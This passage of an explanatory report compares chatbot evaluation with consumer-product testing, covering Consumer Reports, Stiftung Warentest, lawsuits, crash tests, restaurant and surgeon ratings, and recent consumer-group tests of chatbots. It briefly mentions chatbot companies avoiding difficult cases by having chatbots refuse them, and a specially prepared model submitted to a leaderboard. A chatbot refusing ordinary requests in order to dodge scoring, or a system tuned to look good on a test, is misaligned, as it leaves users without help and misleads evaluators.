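The promise is meant for monitoring "systemic" risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and large-scale manipulation, so it would probably not cover a comparison of how well chatbots report the news. A company can also decline to open a model it considers at least as safe as one already assessed. The company publishes the criteria for choosing evaluators and handles the applications. A researcher who never applied, or whose application the company rejected, still has no protection beyond the ordinary terms of service.

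## What does the history of consumer-product testing show?

Like chatbot testers, consumer organizations publish bad scores about companies that can sue them. They have compared household products for 90 years, and official graders have since begun rating restaurants and surgeons. Ratings have led manufacturers to redesign products, particularly when they expected the tester to test again. But some carmakers strengthened only the side of the car that testers crashed, and some surgeons may have avoided the sickest patients.

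### How the established testers work

Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that began in 1936 as Consumers Union, buys every product it rates. Its *Research & Testing* says that its shoppers, some of them anonymous, pay full price in ordinary stores, and that it accepts no free samples or advertising. A manufacturer therefore can't submit a specially prepared version, as Meta did with Llama 4 for a chatbot leaderboard. The organization has 63 laboratories and a 327-acre center for testing cars, so it can repeat a test years later.

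Product testing is expensive. Consumer Reports' *Fighting for Safety, Health, and Fairness* reports that the organization spends $33 million a year on it. Consumer Reports bought and tested more than 2,300 products in 2025, which works out to about $14,000 each. Testing chatbots takes much less equipment, and the fees for a study like the Stanford news test would be under $1,000.

Consumer Reports also invites about 3 million members a year to report how their own products have held up. A similar survey of chatbot users could give researchers some idea of how often people run into a failure, which they can't learn from test prompts.

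Consumer Reports gets most of its money from members and donors, and advertises itself as free of corporate funding. But it also sells subscriptions to its data and lists manufacturers among the intended customers. That gives it a commercial relationship with companies it rates, although they don't pay for their ratings.

The German parliament set up Stiftung Warentest, a consumer-testing foundation, in 1964. The foundation says it too buys products anonymously and keeps advertising out of its magazines, but it sends the products to independent laboratories that follow its instructions. The government stopped its regular grants after 2023, once the foundation had built its full endowment. Stiftung Warentest's *Jahresbericht 2023* (2023), its annual report, records 348 investigations that year and a surplus of €3.7 million, helped by good investment returns, even though many readers were canceling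 print subscriptions. An endowment makes it easier for an organization to publish dull results or repeat old tests that will make no headlines.

### What manufacturers may say before publication

German manufacturers have a formal role in planning Stiftung Warentest's tests. The foundation's advisory council has six representatives of industry, six of consumers and six independent experts. *Industrievertretung in der Stiftung Warentest*, a guide from the Federation of German Industries (BDI), explains how companies can use their influence. The council can object to a planned test, but a lasting objection takes three-quarters of all its members, or 14 of 18 votes, so industry representatives would need the votes of eight other members. Even then, the foundation can go ahead if its supervisory board agrees unanimously.

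A separate panel of three to ten experts, including people nominated by industry, advises on the products and methods for each comparison. Before publication, the foundation sends each company the measurements for its product but withholds the grade, so the company can point out mistakes without being able to bargain over the result. After publication, the company can inspect the laboratory report and, some months later, buy back the tested item.

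University researchers could easily copy the most useful part of this procedure by sending a company its own chatbot's answers, with the dates and settings, while holding back the scores and ranking. If the test had used the wrong model, the company could say so before newspapers published the result.

The BDI guide also explains why companies take bad grades seriously. Some supply contracts between manufacturers and retailers contain clauses about the foundation's verdicts, so a bad grade can damage a manufacturer's relationship with a large customer as well as with shoppers. The guide advises companies to treat the result as constructive criticism and improve the product before the next test. Because the BDI represents manufacturers, its guide is good evidence that repeated testing influences them, though it gives no figures.

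Consumer-product testing doesn't always lead companies to improve. In 2023 Stiftung Warentest repeated a test of digital insurance brokers whose advice it had previously criticized, and found that hardly anything had changed.

Shoppers respond to some ratings. In early 2007, Consumer Reports published alarming crash results for infant car seats, then withdrew them about two weeks later because the side-impact tests had simulated much higher speeds than intended. Uri Simonsohn, a behavioral scientist, analyzed 5,471 online auctions of car seats from before, during and after those two weeks. Buyers responded to the ratings until Consumer Reports withdrew them, then promptly stopped. This is much stronger evidence than a survey asking people whether they read reviews. But the buyers were already choosing a car seat, and the ratings named particular models.

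### When manufacturers sue

A German maker of ski bindings sued Stiftung Warentest over a 1969 comparison. In 1975 the Federal Court of Justice rejected the claim and set out what a fair product test requires. According to the BDI guide's summary of the ruling, testers must be neutral and competent, and must try to be objective. Their methods must be reasonable and their conclusions defensible, but the results don't have to be correct. Deliberately misjudging products or choosing a one-sided selection would break the rules.

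The same court ruled for the foundation again in 1987, in a case about garden shredders. The foundation had given the machines a failing overall grade because they failed on safety, regardless of their other results. The court also allowed it to set stricter requirements than the official industry standard. A chatbot benchmark could similarly fail a chatbot for telling a user to stop taking medication, even if its grammar was good and its dates were accurate.

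Because of these rulings, the guide warns companies that suing is usually slow, expensive and unlikely to succeed. When BDI wrote it, no court had issued a final judgment ordering the foundation to pay damages. But in 2025 a regional court in Frankenthal found the foundation liable in principle over a flawed test of smoke alarms, though the ruling was open to appeal.

American law protects testers in a different way. In 1970 Consumer Reports wrote that musical instruments heard through a pair of Bose loudspeakers tended to wander "about the room". Bose sued for product disparagement, and the engineer responsible testified that the sound had moved along the wall between the speakers. The trial judge ruled that the phrase was false and that the engineer must have known it, and awarded Bose about $115,000.

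An appeals court threw out the award, and the US Supreme Court agreed in *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union* (1984). Bose had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. A poor choice of words was not enough to prove this. The evidence had to be clear and convincing, a higher standard than "more likely than not", and appeals judges had to examine it themselves instead of accepting the trial judge's finding. However, the Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the actual malice standard applies to product disparagement. Consumers Union also did not win until 14 years after the article appeared.

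Suzuki's case came closer to succeeding because Suzuki attacked the test itself. In 1988 Consumers Union rated the Suzuki Samurai, a small off-road vehicle, "Not Acceptable" after it tipped up on two wheels in a sharp avoidance maneuver. The Samurai had completed the original course without tipping, but it tipped after the testers changed the course. Consumers Union said the new course better represented a road emergency, while Suzuki said the testers had kept going until they got the result they wanted.

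Federal safety officials declined to open a defect investigation in 1988 and criticized the test as unscientific. Suzuki sued in 1996, after Consumers Union repeated the story in an anniversary issue. A trial judge dismissed the case, but in 2002 the Ninth Circuit ruled 2–1 that a jury should hear it, since jurors could reasonably conclude that the testers had rigged the result. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2003.

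The two sides settled in July 2004, and neither paid the other. Consumers Union stood by its test but agreed to clarify that when it said the Samurai easily rolls over, it meant in severe turns like those on its course. By then, each side had paid for eight years of litigation.

Chatbot researchers are open to Suzuki's accusation if they keep rewriting prompts until one company's product fails. Using a determined simulated user, like the one in the McGill study, is easier to defend because every chatbot faces the same procedure. Writing down the procedure before testing and recording the reason for any change would help show that the researchers had not chosen the result in advance.

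### Crash tests and the side nobody tested

Euro NCAP, a crash-testing program backed by European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, published its first results in February 1997. It crashed seven small cars and gave them star ratings. The Rover 100 got only one star for protecting adults, and Rover stopped making it about a year later. The rating probably led Rover to drop the car sooner, but its basic design dated from 1980, so Rover would have had to replace it soon anyway.

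Carmakers complained that Euro NCAP's test was so severe that no car could earn four stars. Five months later, a Volvo S40 did. The result showed that a safer design was already possible, much as the better models in the delusion study did for chatbots. It doesn't show that ratings had improved the car, because Volvo launched it before Euro NCAP published anything.

Later cars scored far higher in Euro NCAP's crash tests, partly because of the ratings and partly because of new European crash-safety laws that took effect in 1998. The legally required frontal test ran at 56 km/h and Euro NCAP's at 64 km/h, so the star ratings rewarded companies for exceeding the legal minimum.

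Researchers have also checked whether crash-test star ratings predict injuries in real crashes. In 2002 Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall studied two-car collisions in Sweden, comparing cars that had hit each other to reduce the effect of differences in crash severity. The risk of serious or fatal injury was about 30% lower in cars with three or four stars than in cars with two stars or no rating. They found no such advantage for minor injuries.

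A less encouraging British study, by María Seguí-Gómez and colleagues, compared Euro NCAP's scores for particular parts of the body with injuries to those parts in crashes between 1996 and 2005. After allowing for seat belts, vehicle weight and crash severity, they found a statistically significant relationship only for the pelvis and upper leg in frontal crashes. An overall rating can therefore be useful even if its separate components predict little. Chatbot researchers seldom have anything like accident records to check a score against.

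The clearest evidence that ratings changed cars comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. In 2012 it introduced a "small overlap" test, in which the outer quarter of a car's front on the driver's side hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. Only 3 of the first 11 cars earned one of the top two ratings. US law did not require the test, but by 2016, according to IIHS, 13 carmakers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those models then earned the top rating.

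IIHS then wondered whether passengers had benefited too. In 2016 it ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all of which had the top rating on the driver's side:

| Performance on the passenger's side | Number of SUVs |
|---|---|
| Good | 1 |
| Acceptable | 3 |
| Marginal | 2 |
| Poor | 1 |

The Toyota RAV4 did worst. The barrier pushed its structure 13 inches further into the passenger's space than it had into the driver's, and the door came open. Some manufacturers had evidently strengthened the tested side more than the other. This still improved the cars, since every trip has a driver and many have no front passenger. IIHS later estimated that drivers of cars with the top small-overlap rating were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with the worst. But a buyer could reasonably have assumed that the rating covered both front seats.

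Testing the passenger's side is like asking a chatbot new questions about the same problem after the company has seen the published ones. IIHS found the weakness because it had the money and equipment to run an unannounced test. It began publishing passenger-side ratings in 2017 and made them part of its top safety award, which gave carmakers a reason to fix that side too. Re-testing a chatbot with new questions would give its developer little reason to fix the wider problem if no further tests followed.

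### Grades for restaurants

In 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a letter grade for hygiene to display in the window, shortly after a television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. A score of at least 90 out of 100 earned an A. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the grade, while others at first made this optional, which let the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie compare the two approaches in their 2003 study, *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*.

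Jin and Leslie found that inspection scores rose and that customers began to pay attention to hygiene. They estimated that revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. They also compared hospital admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, and concluded that the grade cards had cut admissions by about 20%. Customers moving to cleaner restaurants couldn't fully explain that drop, so kitchens seemed to have become cleaner too.

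The health result became a standard example of how publishing information can protect people, but Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader challenged it in 2019 with better data. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades began, so illness was bound to fall afterward. They found the same apparent effect when they ran the analysis on other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading.

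That criticism removes the best evidence that the cards prevented illness, but it doesn't overturn the finding on revenue. Higher inspection scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, because an inspector may be reluctant to give 89 when 90 earns an A. Crediting a benchmark with making chatbots safer can repeat the original illness study's mistake. If researchers test chatbots just after an unusually bad release, the next version is likely to do better whatever they publish. The unnamed products missing from the Gender Shades and BBC re-tests would have provided the same kind of comparison as the other counties.

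### Report cards for surgeons

New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s. The states adjusted the rates for how ill each patient was, because otherwise a surgeon who took difficult cases would look worse than one who avoided them. But a surgeon may see signs of risk that the adjustment leaves out.

Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 ordinary patients, each with a 2% risk of dying, and 20 very sick ones, each with a 15% risk. If the formula used to predict deaths puts the risk for the very sick at only 10%, it predicts 3.6 deaths, while the actual risks imply an average of 4.6. The surgeon's published death rate will therefore tend to be 28% higher than predicted. If the surgeon stops treating the very sick, both figures fall to 1.6, and the surgeon looks average without having become more skillful.

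David Dranove and colleagues looked for this behavior in *Is More Information Better?* (2003). They used records of elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994 to compare changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. Bypass patients in the two states became relatively healthier, as one would expect if surgeons were avoiding difficult cases. To judge the effect on patients, the researchers looked at everyone admitted with a heart attack, including those who never got surgery. Costs rose and outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients. They concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

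Other studies suggest that publishing death rates helped patients. In 1998 Eric Peterson and colleagues reported that deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery had fallen by 33% among New York's Medicare patients between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. They found no sign that more patients had to leave the state for surgery. David Cutler, Robert Huckman and Mary Beth Landrum found in 2004 that New York hospitals whose published death rates were high lost about a tenth of their bypass patients in the next year, and that their results later improved. These studies don't settle the question, because turning away high-risk patients also lowers the death rate among those who have surgery. Dranove's group avoided that problem by including patients who had no operation.

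In a 2013 study, Jonathan Kolstad found that Pennsylvania surgeons responded about four times as strongly to learning how they compared with their colleagues as to the prospect of losing patients, which helps explain why some of them improved. A published ranking can therefore work through professional pride even if few customers read it. Chatbot engineers may feel a similar pride, although none is personally responsible for a chatbot's score the way a surgeon is for an operation.

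Chatbot companies can also avoid difficult cases by having the chatbot refuse them. Dranove's method suggests that researchers should measure what happens to every user who asks for help, including those who get no answer.

### What consumer groups have done with chatbots

Consumer organizations have begun to test chatbots. In September 2025, the British group Which? asked six AI tools 40 questions about money, law, health, and travel and consumer rights. It used a British internet address and a clean browser each time, so the answers were roughly what a new visitor would see. Its experts, including staff from its legal and money helplines, marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which included warning people to get professional advice.

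One question deliberately misstated the annual allowance for ISAs, which are tax-free savings accounts, by asking how to invest £25,000 when the limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could lead someone to break the tax rules. The results came out on November 18, 2025, according to MLex's *Meta AI, ChatGPT among AI chatbots giving risky advice* (2025), only about two months after the test.

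In 2026 Which? tested the free versions of five of these tools again, this time with 15 questions about personal finance:

| Tool | 40 questions, September 2025 (%) | 15 money questions, 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71 | 60 |
| Google AI Overviews | 70 | 63 |
| Gemini | 69 | 68 |
| Copilot | 68 | 66 |
| ChatGPT | 64 | 60 |
| Meta AI | 55 | Not tested |

All five scores fell, but this doesn't show that the tools got worse, because the questions covered different subjects and the second marking scheme added honesty and combined relevance with usefulness. Perplexity's move from first place to joint last is also hard to interpret with only 15 questions. If Which? had repeated the money questions from the first test alongside new ones of similar difficulty, it could have told readers whether any company had improved.

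The companies' replies give little sign of specific changes. In 2025 Google told Which? that it uses examples of errors in AI Overviews to improve its systems, but did not say it had fixed the errors Which? found. OpenAI recommended its search tool and its newest model. Microsoft said it encouraged people to verify answers and remained committed to listening to feedback, and it repeated both points almost word for word in 2026. Meta did not comment in 2025, and Perplexity did not respond to either test.

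By 2026 Google and OpenAI were disputing Which?'s results. Google told Which? that 15 questions were not a representative sample and that it hadn't been able to see the actual searches or answers. OpenAI said that its own test, with search switched on, had produced different results. Google's objection about sample size is fair. Stiftung Warentest's procedure of sending measurements in advance would have prevented the complaint about missing answers. OpenAI could have published the answers from its own test.

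Stiftung Warentest tested chatbots as symptom checkers in its August 2026 issue. Kurier's *ChatGPT als Arzt?* (2026) reports that the organization described typical complaints from five conditions, including angina, depression and a slipped disc, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Medical specialists and a psychotherapist judged the answers. ChatGPT recognized all five conditions and did best, followed by Claude and DeepSeek. When the user mentioned suicidal thoughts, all five chatbots consistently recommended sources of help, and Claude displayed buttons for calling a crisis line.

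The foundation still would not recommend the chatbots without reservation, partly because it was unclear what the companies do with health information. It had also examined what data each service transmitted, which academic benchmarks of answers usually don't cover. The test covered only five conditions, so the ranking is weak evidence of which chatbot gives the best medical advice. But the full test came with a complete prompt template, so companies and researchers can repeat it. Kurier reported no response from the companies.

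Consumer Reports has run smaller trials in subjects where it already has expertise. When it asked for help with buying a car, ChatGPT recommended some that did not exist, including a 2026 version of a model that Cadillac had already discontinued in the US. Consumer Reports also found that Gemini invented options. NewsChannel 5's *Consumer Reports experts put AI chatbots to the test!* reported that, in another trial, Gemini got most of the advice on carbon monoxide alarms right but suggested putting one inside an attached garage. Neither account mentions a fix.

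Companies respond more warmly to good grades. After a Swiss university of applied sciences rated Copilot "Good" overall, Microsoft publicized the result and linked to coverage by Kassensturz, a consumer program on Swiss public television. Microsoft said the results confirmed Copilot's strengths and showed where it could improve. A company that advertises a rating will find it harder to dismiss the same test if the next grade is worse. Stiftung Warentest charges manufacturers to use its logo when they advertise their grades.

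### Which conditions do chatbots meet?

| Condition | Established product tests | Deployed chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| A stable product | Usually | No |
| An agreed measure of harm | Yes for crashes, harder for surgery | For plain factual errors, but not for delusion or dependence |
| A purchase decision | Yes | Mainly for organizations and paying users |
| Steady income for testers | Yes | Yes for consumer groups, seldom for university teams |
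| Power to re-test | Yes | Yes technically, but access can end |
| A regulator who takes up results | Sometimes | Only in a few cases |

The biggest difference between chatbots and most consumer products is that chatbots change more often. For one test of beard trimmers, Stiftung Warentest had a machine cut horsehair until each trimmer had done the equivalent of seven years' work. No company keeps a chatbot unchanged for nearly that long, so chatbot test results go out of date sooner. But the foundation has adapted to electronics that are quickly replaced by newer models. It tests many of them continuously, posts results in an online database soon after each test, and shares the cost with consumer groups in other countries. Chatbot testers could do the same, with each group contributing questions in its own language.

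People agree that a broken leg is a harm, and a crash-test dummy can measure the force that would cause one. The ISA question is almost as clear, because the law sets the limit. It is much harder to agree on how strongly a chatbot should challenge a user's strange belief, or when its friendliness starts to encourage dependence. Consumer groups have sensibly begun with questions their own experts can answer.

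Most people open a free chatbot, often because it came with their phone or search engine, so they have no obvious moment to consult a rating, as they would when buying a car seat. On the other hand, switching to another free chatbot costs nothing. Hospitals and schools, which do buy chatbots, could put test results into their contracts, as some German retailers do.

Universities have the expertise to design chatbot tests but usually lack an endowment or millions of subscribers to pay for repeated testing. Consumer groups have steadier funding and a large audience. In 2026, the consumer group Which? based part of its marking scheme on HELM, a framework for evaluating language models that Stanford researchers developed. A university could write and check the questions, while a consumer group could run the tests every few months and have its own lawyers available if a company objected.

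Regulators have sometimes made product tests more powerful, but testers have often had to start without their support. Federal officials rejected the Samurai test in 1988, but after Congress passed a law in 2000, the government began running its own rollover test with moving vehicles. For chatbots, the nearest equivalent is the European Commission's questions to Microsoft about Bing. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority commissioned a review of AI in finance that discussed whether AI companies might have to compensate consumers for inaccurate advice. Which? says they don't have to yet, so someone who exceeds the ISA limit because a chatbot missed the mistake can't claim such compensation from the company.
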